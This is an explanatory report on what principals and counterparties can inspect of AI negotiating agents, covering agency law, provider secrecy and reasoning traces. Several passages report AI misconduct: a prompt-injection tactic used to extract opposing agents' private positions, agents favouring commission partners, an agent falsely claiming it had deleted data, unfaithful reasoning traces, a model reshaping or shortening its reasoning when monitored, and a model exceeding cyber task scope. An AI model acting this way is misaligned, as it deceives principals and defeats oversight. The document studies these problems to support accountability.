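# What a principal and a counterparty may each inspect when an AI agent negotiates

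## What is there to inspect in a negotiating agent, and who wants to see it?

An AI negotiating agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that bargains on someone's behalf. It reads the other side's messages, writes replies, makes and answers offers, and in some deployments closes the deal without a person's approval. Its principal is the person or organisation it represents. The counterparty is the party on the other side and any agent acting for it. The principal wants to inspect the agent in order to supervise it, while the counterparty wants to gain an advantage over it or some assurance that its statements and commitments are reliable.

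Suppose a manufacturer sends an agent to buy a machine part, with permission to pay up to $95. The part costs the supplier $70, and the supplier would take any price above that. The supplier knows only that the buyer's limit is between $70 and $100. Each side's reservation value is the worst terms it would still accept, which here is $95 for the buyer and $70 for the supplier. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal, and their total gain of $25 is the surplus. The price determines only how they split it, so at $80 the buyer gains $15 and the supplier $10. If the supplier learned that the buyer would pay $95, it would have little reason to settle at $80.

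Besides a price limit, the buyer's instructions will include other terms, such as which part to buy, how many, by what date, and when the agent must ask a person. These instructions, which set the agent's authority and its limits, are the mandate. The mandate's price limit need not equal the reservation value, since a cautious buyer might authorise the agent to pay up to $90 while being willing to pay $95 itself. In the example, the two are equal.

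### Agents already at work

*Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators to conclude binding supplier deals. The figures that follow come from the companies selling the agents. Pactum, which supplies Walmart's agent, reports more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations and over $500 million of spending at the industrial group Honeywell in *How Honeywell is Running Autonomous Procurement at Enterprise Scale*, though the same page later gives the sum as "nearly half a billion". Vertice (2026) claims more than 4,000 live negotiations and an average saving of 18% for Ana, its agent for software purchases.

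Negotiating agents vary in how much they do alone. Software from Duvo.ai, a European company, answers suppliers' price proposals on behalf of retailers and calls in a person when a supplier gets angry or rejects too many offers. The company's chief executive says customers cannot expect full autonomy (Modern Retail, *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors*, 2026).

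Consumers have begun to use AI agents to deal with companies' customer service. Clubic's *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards* describes an engineer who had ChatGPT renegotiate his Verizon internet plan, which lowered the monthly price from $94.99 to $69.99 after a little over an hour of live discussion. Meta launched its agent Muse in September 2026, and a user in Houston had it cancel one subscription by phone and negotiate a lower price for another. Meta says more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent in the first month and a half, although shopping is the most common use (WQCS, *AI agents can save you money*, 2026).

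ConsumerAffairs' *Could AI help you in your encounters with customer service?* reports that 35% of 1,000 US consumers surveyed by Capacity, which sells customer-service automation, had used an AI agent for a service request. Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase ban AI agents from transacting for customers, according to CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*.

### What an inspector could look at

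Such an agent combines a model, which generates text, with a scaffold of tools, prompts and feedback loops that let it act. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), a paper about testing agents, divides an agent's run into inputs, execution and outputs. For the $95 buyer, that division gives roughly the following list.

| Item | What the supplier would learn | What the buyer would learn |
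|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | Nothing new in the text, which it already has; perhaps the limit, from patterns in it | Whether the agent gave something away or promised too much |
| Mandate: authority and limits | The $95, and that the agent may commit the buyer | Whether the software recorded the buyer's wishes correctly |
| System prompt: standing instructions that the model reads before the talks | Tactics, priorities, any deadline, often the limit as well | What others added to the buyer's own instructions |
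| Model identity: which model and version | How such models tend to bargain, and what to practise against | Whether the model is good enough for the job |
| Policy: the rule, written or learned, that determines what the agent does in each situation | The agent's next move, for instance that it goes to $90 after three refusals | How the agent would act in cases it has not yet met |
| Reasoning trace: text the model produces while working towards an answer | Which offers the agent is weighing at that moment | A stated reason for each concession, and signs of a misunderstanding |
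| Logs: the stored record of inputs, steps and outputs | How the buyer bargained in the past, for use in the next deal | Material for correcting the agent or fighting a dispute |

An agent's messages can reveal more than the buyer expects. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a language-model agent shopped for headphones over up to four turns with a seller's agent. In half of the 720 runs, the buyer's agent worked from a description of the customer, such as a consultant who flies often, that named no dollar amount. In the other half, it had a dollar budget and was told to keep it secret. A separate model then read only the transcript and guessed the most the customer would pay. Its guesses rose dollar for dollar with the true figure when the agent had a description (a slope of 1.00), but only 21 cents per dollar when it had a secret budget (a slope of 0.21).

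An agent that was given a number and told not to reveal it therefore leaked less, though still something. Leaving the number out did not protect the buyer when the prompt described the buyer instead. How far this applies to the machine part is unclear, because the customers' limits ran from $50 to $500 and guesses made from the descriptions missed by $48 on average, more than the $30 range the supplier starts with.

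The principal also has reason to read the messages, because the agent may disclose private information. One Muse user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without his permission.

The system prompt can matter as much as the limit. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. The buyer knew the demand for the product and the supplier did not. One setting in the prompts, a number for how much delay costs, accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the surplus. Both agents knew these numbers, so the result does not measure what a supplier would gain by reading a secret one.

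Counterparties may also try to read an agent's prompt without asking. PYMNTS reports that one successful entry in a contest of over 180,000 negotiations, run by MIT researchers, used prompt injection to get opposing agents to reveal their private positions. Prompt injection means slipping text into a message that the other model treats as an instruction.

Even the name of the model is informative. When Liang and Xu let models bargain against copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. When flagship models from different companies met, Qwen kept only 27% of the surplus as the seller. A supplier with figures like these could choose which agent to send against a known opponent. The buyer would look at how often a model accepts a contract that loses money for one party, which happened in 19.2% of negotiations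 with the weakest tier of models and never with the flagships. Individual models can differ widely from the averages (among the Qwen models alone, the buyer's share ran from 53% to 91%), and a new model version could change the figures.

The policy is the hardest item to hand over, because often no document contains it. A simple bot may follow a written rule, such as raising the bid by $3 after each refusal and stopping at $95. In a language-model agent, the trained model, the system prompt and the scaffold together produce the policy. Anyone who wants to know it has to run all three together on many cases or infer it from the agent's past behaviour.

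Access to the reasoning trace depends on the product. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used general-purpose agents. Ten show detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and six show only summarised reasoning.

### Who looks, when, and in what form

Two companies often shape how the buyer's agent behaves. The provider trains or serves the model. The deployer, in the example a procurement-software firm, builds the agent on that model and offers it to the buyer. OpenAI is both provider and deployer of ChatGPT Agent.

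When one company provides the model and another operates the agent, each sees different information. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies how to trace a harmful agent to the account behind it, and the setup it describes fits negotiation well. The provider can log each input and output with its time and account, but it sees neither the agent's tools nor its actions in the outside world. The operator controls the prompts, the tools and the surrounding software. An outsider sees only the agent's outward behaviour. Staufer and colleagues note that companies building agents on someone else's platform cannot inspect how the underlying model works. The buyer may therefore find that nobody holds the complete record of a negotiation, and that assembling it requires help from both companies.

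Auditors and courts are outside the negotiation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers audits of leading AI companies as a whole, argues that high levels of assurance will probably require access as deep as a model's weights, the numbers set by training. It also warns that such access exposes valuable material to leaks and theft. Auditing the buyer's agent would create a smaller risk of the same kind, since the auditor would know the $95. A court can order people to hand over records, but it usually does so after a deal has gone wrong.

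The value of inspecting an agent depends on when it happens. Before the talks, the buyer can still correct a mistake easily, and a supplier that inspects the agent can use what it learns throughout the negotiation. Vendr, a negotiation service now owned by Vertice, asks customers to approve the strategy and target before its agent sends anything. During the talks, Vertice lets a customer's team review every round or leave its agent, Ana, to negotiate alone. The reviewer can also be software. According to Clubic, Meta has a second agent, Sentinel, approve each action that Muse sends out to the internet.

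*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, by Revilla and Saenz, recommends that companies start with systems that only assist a human negotiator, then let software adjust prices within set limits, and only later let it negotiate from start to finish. Companies that follow this advice will gradually stop watching the talks as they happen. At the last stage, the buyer supervises mostly by setting the limits beforehand and reading the record afterwards.

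The record may contain little detail. Grok Bot, an agent that phones businesses for paying subscribers, sends back a summary of the call, according to an Elon Musk post cited in PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook*. An inspection after signing comes too late for the supplier to change the price of this part, but the $95 would still be useful when the buyer orders again.

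Inspection can take several forms. With a full view, the inspector sees the material itself, while the reader of a summary relies on whoever wrote it. A yes-or-no certificate answers a single question, such as whether the agent has authority to pay $85. In an escrow audit, an outsider sees the confidential material and reports only agreed findings to the other side.

Even a certificate can reveal information about the buyer's limit. A supplier that asks about $85 and gets a yes learns that the limit is at least $85, and it can then ask about $90. If it asks only after both sides have agreed on $85, the answer reveals almost nothing.

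### Overseers and adversaries

A simple rule would be to show everything to overseers and nothing to adversaries. It fails because several of these parties are both.

The supplier wants a price as close to $95 as it can get. It also takes a risk if it starts production based on a program's message. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a business contacted by a customer's agent does not know who the customer is, whether the customer authorised the agent, how far that authority goes, or whether this is the agent the customer set up. These are fair questions, even though the supplier's interests conflict with the buyer's. The paper proposes checking the agent's request against its mandate at the point of decision. In the example, this suits the buyer only if the supplier receives the result of the check and never the mandate itself, which contains the $95 figure.

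*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that agency law assumes an agent warrants its own authority, so the third party does not have to verify it. This assumption does not cover other claims made during the talks. Vertice says that Ana has used its knowledge of other vendors' pricing to challenge an offer. If the buyer's agent writes that a rival has quoted $78 for the part, the supplier has good reason to ask whether the quote exists, and the buyer could prove that it does without revealing its own limit.

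The buyer also has mixed motives when it asks to see the supplier's agent. It may want proof that the part meets its specification, but it would also like to know about the $70. According to Modern Retail, Duvo.ai already estimates a supplier's costs and acceptable margin before it answers a price proposal.

The companies behind a buyer's agent have their own interests. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for providers, advertisers and others whose aims shape an agent that supposedly works for its user. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) gives the example of a conversational agent that favours an advertiser without the user's knowledge. It points out that the fiduciary duty of loyalty would require disclosure of such a conflict but does not currently extend to these systems. Lindsay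 Owens of the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative told CBS News that companies could be steering users towards products on which they earn commissions. These sources raise concerns about incentives, but none documents a negotiating agent that put another party's interests ahead of its principal's.

A buyer could not tell from the price whether the agent bargained hard or gave way early for someone else's benefit. Either way, a deal at $88 is within the mandate and leaves the buyer $7 better off. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on behalf of individual users, also concludes that an agreement does not prove that the agent represented its principal faithfully.

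A provider may also serve both sides of the same deal. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent could easily send their prompts to the same company. Its logs might then contain both the $95 and the $70.

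## What is a principal entitled to see of its own agent?

If the buyer of the machine part sent a human purchasing agent, the law would entitle the buyer to a good deal of information. In the United States, agency law comes mostly from state court decisions. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised it in 2006 in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Courts rely heavily on the Restatement, although it is not a statute. Two of its sections cover what an agent must tell the principal and what records the agent must keep.

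### What a human agent must report

Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows or should know, if the principal would want them or they matter to the agent's work. Suppose the supplier offers the part for $84 with delivery two weeks late. The agent refuses because of the buyer's deadline and later agrees on $88 for delivery on time. The buyer might have preferred to wait and save $4, so a human agent who never mentioned the $84 offer would probably be in breach.

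The principal can narrow this duty by telling the agent what it does not want to hear about. The duty also excludes facts that the agent cannot pass on without violating a superior duty to someone else. If the agent learned in confidence what another client paid this supplier, it would have to keep that price from the buyer, however useful.

The exception would not let the agent hide a conflict of interest. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, summarises the Restatement as allowing an agent to serve several principals only with the informed consent of all of them. An agent that also worked for the supplier would therefore have to tell the buyer that it did, but it would still keep the supplier's $70 figure confidential.

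Section 8.12 requires the agent to keep the principal's property apart from its own, and to keep and hand over accounts of the money and property it received or paid out for the principal. For the machine part, the account would show the $88 and any rebate. It would not show the $84 offer, because no money changed hands. Most of what a buyer would want to know about the talks therefore falls under section 8.11.

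### Who carries the duties when the agent is software

A program cannot owe these duties. Legal agency begins when one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control, and software does not agree to anything. Penalties do not work on a language model either, because it has no money, reputation or licence to lose. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of an agent who may spend $100 on overnight delivery and spends $150. A human agent would owe the principal the $50 difference if the extra spending was unauthorised.

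The companies behind the agent would have to bear these duties. The deployer is the obvious candidate, since it has a contract with the buyer and runs the software that every offer passes through. The provider is harder to hold responsible, because the buyer often has no contract with it. Some scholars would hold providers liable as employers are for their employees' wrongs. Cheong and colleagues doubt that this works, because courts ask whether the employee was acting within the job or for personal reasons, and that question makes little sense for a program.

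*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, and lost. Because Air Canada was the chatbot's principal, the case suggests that the buyer may have to answer for what its agent tells the supplier, but it does not settle what a deployer must tell the buyer.

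Legislators could settle what a principal is entitled to see of its own agent. Cheong and colleagues point to the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which imposes fiduciary and disclosure duties on advisory firms and coordinates their responsibilities with those of brokers and custodians. Without a similar statute for AI agents, the buyer would be safest writing the right to a record into its contract with the deployer.

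### Does agency law fit AI agents at all?

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, and Deven Desai, a law professor, wrote *AI Agents and the Law* and the 2026 article. They use agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and ask which technical measures would satisfy that specification. They do not want courts to treat software as a legal agent.

Law and computer science share the problem that nobody can write complete instructions. The law handles it with implied authority, which lets an agent do whatever it reasonably understands the task to require. Developers handle it by training models to act in line with people's values.

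Riedl and Desai see a gap in how that training handles loyalty. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and never learns of the lower price. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

One proposal is to train models to be loyal to the user within the law, and to rely on the existing systems of online commerce, such as payment checks and chargebacks, for ordinary mistakes. A 2026 article by the same writers adds explanations to the proposal, both before and after the agent acts, and argues that software may be easier to monitor than a person.

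Under this proposal, a bad bargain still passes all the commercial checks. They would catch a payment the buyer cannot cover, and a chargeback might undo the purchase of the wrong part, but neither would reveal that the agent paid $88 for a part it could have had for $80. Loyalty training might prevent that, but the company that does the training may itself have the conflict of interest, so the buyer would need some way to check.

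Cheong and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that current AI agents cannot meet any of four central duties: loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. On disclosure, they collect evidence that models report their own behaviour unreliably. Models tend to overstate their confidence, and their written reasoning can omit what determined the answer. In one case an agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but it had removed them only from a memory file, and they were still in the text of the current session. The cost of a task is also hard to predict, since the computing one model used on the same coding task varied by up to 30 times between runs.

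This is good evidence against relying on an agent's account of itself, and it weakens Desai and Riedl's hope for explanations. A human buyer's explanation of why they gave way at $88 may not be reliable either. The evidence counts for much less against a record kept by other means. The software around the model handles every offer and message and can store each one as it passes. Section 8.11 is mainly about facts, such as whether the supplier offered $84, which no model has to remember or interpret. Cheong and colleagues themselves call for logs that show which company shaped the agent's behaviour and when a provider's rules overrode the user's goals.

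### What two experiments show about judging by results

Two experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, give reasons to doubt that a buyer can judge an agent well from its deals alone, without checking the record.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace the company set up in December 2025 for 69 employees in San Francisco, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers went into the agent's system prompt. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

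Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people handed over the goods their agents had sold. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants learned which market was real, and how the four differed, only after completing a survey.

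The table gives the main differences between the models. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What Anthropic compared | Opus relative to Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Sale price of the same item, 44 items sold once by each model | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
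| Price when Opus was the seller, estimated from all 782 deals | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when Opus was the buyer, estimated from all 782 deals | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so a difference of two or three dollars is considerable. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own deals, so the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

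The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results (p = 0.345).

That sample is small, and the 17 to 11 split favors Opus, so a larger group might have shown that people do notice. Participants may also have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars. On the other hand, they saw the results of all four markets before they answered, while a real principal sees only one result and has nothing to compare it with.

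Telling the agent to bargain hard did not help much. Buyers who did this did not pay less, and sellers who did it got about $6 more. But those sellers had also asked for higher prices from the start, and once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The second experiment, described in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), was a book exchange. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their taste, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books to test how well each agent understood its person. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs of books, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It also reports that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the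 agents knew too little about the people they represented.

Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), a Swedish press account of the same report, gives the number of participants as 201. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also to make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from Haiku to Opus gained six times as much, about 0.12. Anthropic concluded that the model matters more than the instructions by rerunning every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

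Some cooperative agents knowingly took a book lower on their employee's list so that everyone would get one, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese press account. An employee could also get a disappointing book because the agent had misjudged their taste or was running on a weak model. Each cause has a different remedy, but the employee could not tell from the book which one applied.

Likewise, the machine-part buyer needs to see how its agent arrived at the $88 deal to know whether to change the instructions, the model or the deployer.

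### A record for the $95 buyer

A usable record could be short. The entries below continue the example, with invented details.

| Entry | What it might contain | What the buyer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate in force | Version approved on 2 October: pay up to $95, delivery by 30 November, do not reveal the deadline | Whether the agent worked from the right instructions |
| Offers received and refused | $94 on time, refused; $84 two weeks late, refused; $88 on time, accepted | Whether the agent turned down something better |
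| Facts disclosed | The delivery deadline, in the agent's third message | Whether the supplier's offers hardened afterwards |
| Model used | Provider, model and version, with any change during the talks | Whether poor prices go with a particular model |
| Departures from instructions | The agent revealed the deadline | Whether to correct the agent or complain to the deployer |

Section 8.12 suggests also showing the principal any payments involved, including any commission the deployer receives from the supplier. Principals need this information because commissions could influence what an agent recommends. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

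The mandate entry should show both what the buyer wrote and how the agent understood its task, because misunderstanding the client was the main weakness in the book exchange. Anthropic has explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules, according to a *Financial Times* source cited by Realtid. A signed mandate would also help the buyer show later what it had authorised.

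The agent should not be the only judge of whether it followed the buyer's instructions. A separate program or a person can compare its messages with those instructions, and the deployer should keep the original messages so that the buyer can verify any summary. The record should also note when a provider's or deployer's rule overrode the buyer's instructions. The buyer may not be able to see those rules, because companies often hide system prompts and reasoning traces, but it can still ask to be told when a conflict occurred.

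### Will anyone read it?

People hire agents to save effort, but reading a record takes effort. In an economic analysis of markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend partly on how users weigh decision quality against effort saved. A company with thousands of automated negotiations will not read thousands of records, and someone who saved $25 on an internet bill probably won't read even one.

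This objection seems right for routine reading. But the record is still useful, because software can flag the few deals that need attention, such as those where the agent refused a lower price or revealed a secret. Large buyers can also compare many deals at once. Anthropic found the gap between Opus and Haiku by analysing hundreds of transactions, and nobody would have discovered it by reading the log of the $38 bike sale.

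Sometimes a question during the talks would help the principal more than any record. If the agent had asked whether two weeks' delay was worth $4, the buyer could have answered in a minute and changed the deal. Too many such questions would defeat the purpose of having an agent. According to Realtid's account, how often an agent should check back is one of the points Anthropic is weighing.

Consumers with a single deal have nothing to compare it with, so they would need someone to test the agent beforehand. According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents to human brokers and advisers, who must pass licensing exams, and suggest that agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Such a certificate would apply only to the version tested. If the deployer later switched to a cheaper model, the consumer would need the model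 entry in the record to find out.

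## What do model providers keep from the principal?

A record of offers and messages shows the machine-part buyer what its agent did, but not the instructions that other companies gave the agent or the text the model wrote before it accepted $88. The deployer and the provider each hold part of this missing material, and both have reasons, some better than others, to withhold it.

### The instructions above the buyer's own

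The agent receives the buyer's instruction to "pay up to $95" last, and several others take priority over it. The provider has already shaped the model in training, partly using a long document about how it should behave, and may add rules when the model is in use. The deployer then writes the system prompt.

According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has OpenAI set the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users steer the work within what both allow. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order of authority as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, while a guideline is a weak default that context can override. The blogger thezvi compared the October text with its predecessor in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and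 found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

In the example, the procurement-software firm is the developer and the buyer is the user. Suppose the firm uses its prompt to tell the agent to close as soon as a price falls within the limit, but the buyer tells the agent that losing the deal is better than taking a first offer. The model should follow the firm, and the buyer would see only that its agent had accepted quickly.

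Anthropic uses a similar scheme, in which Claude trusts Anthropic, the "operators" who build on its models, and the end users, roughly in that order. Anthropic calls all three Claude's principals, which is broader than the word's ordinary meaning, since the user may be the only one with a stake in the deal.

Customers can now read both companies' documents, but they could not always. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how late in 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its own values that was not in the system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and in January 2026 it published the full constitution, which is more than ten times as long as the model's published system prompt. Until then, a customer who had read the whole prompt would have missed most of the written guidance behind the model.

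Published documents cover only part of what shapes the agent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec is not a complete account of training or of every internal policy, and that it describes the model rather than the whole product, which also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. According to Lawfare, Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own products, while other labs keep theirs private. Neither the Spec nor these prompts would show the machine-part buyer the deployer's prompt, which is the one it most needs to see.

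### What the agent may refuse to say, and what it may not lie about

OpenAI and Anthropic both let a deployer keep its system prompt secret. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model may usually name itself and list its tools, but it should treat the steps in its instructions as confidential. If a user asks about them, it should decline to answer, but it should not lie or pretend that they do not exist. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly lets Claude decline to reveal a system prompt or to say which company's model a product runs on, but Claude should not deny being Claude.

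The buyer can ask the agent whether anyone has told it to favour a particular supplier, and an honest "no" would be useful. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the deployer may have told the agent to refuse all questions about its prompt. The buyer would then get the same refusal whether or not a commission exists.

The rule against lying is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI makes truthfulness and objectivity defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, so that any change of stance is visible. But developers can give that instruction as well as users, and they do so in a prompt the user cannot read, so only the developer can see the change.

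OpenAI says it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in "first-party deployments like ChatGPT". The October 2025 Spec also promises openness about significant changes that OpenAI makes to those products through system messages. thezvi reports that the 2026 revision left the red-line principles unchanged. A buyer who negotiates through ChatGPT can therefore cite a public promise, but a buyer who uses a procurement firm's agent built on the same model cannot, unless the firm makes its own.

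Some of Anthropic's rules protect the user whatever the operator says. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, and should never deceive them in ways that could cause real harm. thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes another such rule, that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks. The rule about telling users what it cannot help with is the most useful in a negotiation. If the operator had forbidden any comparison with a certain rival supplier, Claude should tell the buyer that it cannot make the comparison, and the buyer could then make it elsewhere.

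OpenAI's 2026 Spec gives more detail on agents that act for a user. In an example reported in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline before it books a business trip, and must keep to them even if exceeding them would serve the user. In another, a user wants a $150 ticket-change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

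A new section also asks the model to support human oversight and make its actions legible. But the Spec describes what OpenAI wants, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission that current models do not yet fully reflect the text. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (March 2026) released test scenarios for measuring how far OpenAI's models depart from the Spec. These scenarios test only the model, so a buyer cannot use them to learn what a particular deployer has added.

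### How much of the reasoning the buyer sees

The reasoning trace might show the buyer why the agent conceded at $88. By the middle of 2025, the three largest American providers had all chosen to give developers a summary of such traces. The table shows what each provider offered then, according to its developer documentation.

| Provider | What the developer could read | What the developer could not read |
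|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary, if requested | The raw trace, which some customers received in encrypted form to send back with the next request |
| Anthropic | The full trace for Claude 3.7 Sonnet; for most Claude 4 output, a summary written by a second model | The full Claude 4 trace, returned in encrypted form |
| Google | A summary, if requested | The raw trace; an encrypted "thought signature" let the model resume its reasoning |

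All three providers charged for the full reasoning, including the part that customers could not read. Anthropic did let customers arrange access to raw traces through its sales staff. These terms applied to developers. The machine-part buyer may not see even the summary, because the deployer receives it and decides whether to pass it on.

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said it was hiding the model's raw chain of thought because of user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the model's reasoning. The competitive concern is mostly that rivals could copy a model by training their own on its outputs, a practice known as distillation. Step-by-step reasoning is especially useful training data for this.

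OpenAI also had a monitoring reason to withhold the reasoning trace. It wanted to read the trace for signs of manipulation or other trouble, but if it trained the model to keep the trace polite and compliant, the model might learn to leave those signs out. OpenAI therefore left the trace largely untrained and did not want to show customers the unfiltered text. Showing the trace also raises a safety concern, since a model may write down dangerous information before refusing a request.

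Developers objected at once. Simon Willison, who builds software on these models, wrote in 2024 that hiding key details of how a model evaluated his prompt was a big step backwards. A developer who cannot see where the reasoning went wrong has to fix the prompt by trial and error, and still pays for the hidden text.

The fear of copying is a good reason not to publish every trace to every customer, but a much weaker one for refusing a buyer the trace of its own $88 deal when the contract forbids training on it. Anthropic's exception suggests that providers can share traces when a customer matters enough to them. The monitoring argument is stronger, but it assumes that the provider will read the traces on the customer's behalf. A provider watching for sabotage or cyberattacks is unlikely to notice that an agent conceded $8 too early.

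### Why a full trace can still mislead

A buyer who obtained the raw trace would still need to know whether it states the real causes of the decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata.

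The researchers then selected the cases where the model had switched to the hinted answer. The hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. When the hint came with a statement that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Claude's unfaithful traces were longer on average than its faithful ones, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

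A line in a system prompt that favours one supplier could work like a hint. The agent might choose that supplier and justify the choice with sensible points about delivery and quality. The experiment is limited evidence about bargaining, because a model can use a hint without writing out any steps. When a task is too hard to do without them, the trace has to contain more of the real computation. Comparing the cost of five contracts with different delivery dates may be that hard, but deciding whether $88 is good enough probably isn't.

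Models can also alter their traces deliberately. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) considers this possibility. A model that cannot shape its trace on demand will have difficulty hiding anything there from a monitor.

Six months later this was much less true. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* summarises the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model in September 2026. OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether the model could change its reasoning text when told to. The table gives the results for reasoning traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words).

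| Model | Followed the instruction to change its trace |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI describes a decline in "monitorability", meaning that an observer can rely less on the visible reasoning to tell what the model is doing. In some cases, Astra wrote much less reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it. Some successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning text, only commands to tools. When researchers told the model to evade monitoring, monitorability fell further.

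According to the same system card, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI does not claim that the model routinely deceives users. But the company has long justified hiding the trace partly on the grounds that it can monitor the trace itself, and it now reports that this monitoring works less well. It is looking at other methods, including reading the model's internal activity directly, which the buyer cannot do with a closed model.

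Traces are still worth reading because they can reveal problems, although a clean trace is only weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks with a defined scope, and found that the model often acknowledged the scope limits in its reasoning and then exceeded them. Reading those traces would have given a warning.

(These figures belong to GPT-6 Astra. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to developers in November 2026.)

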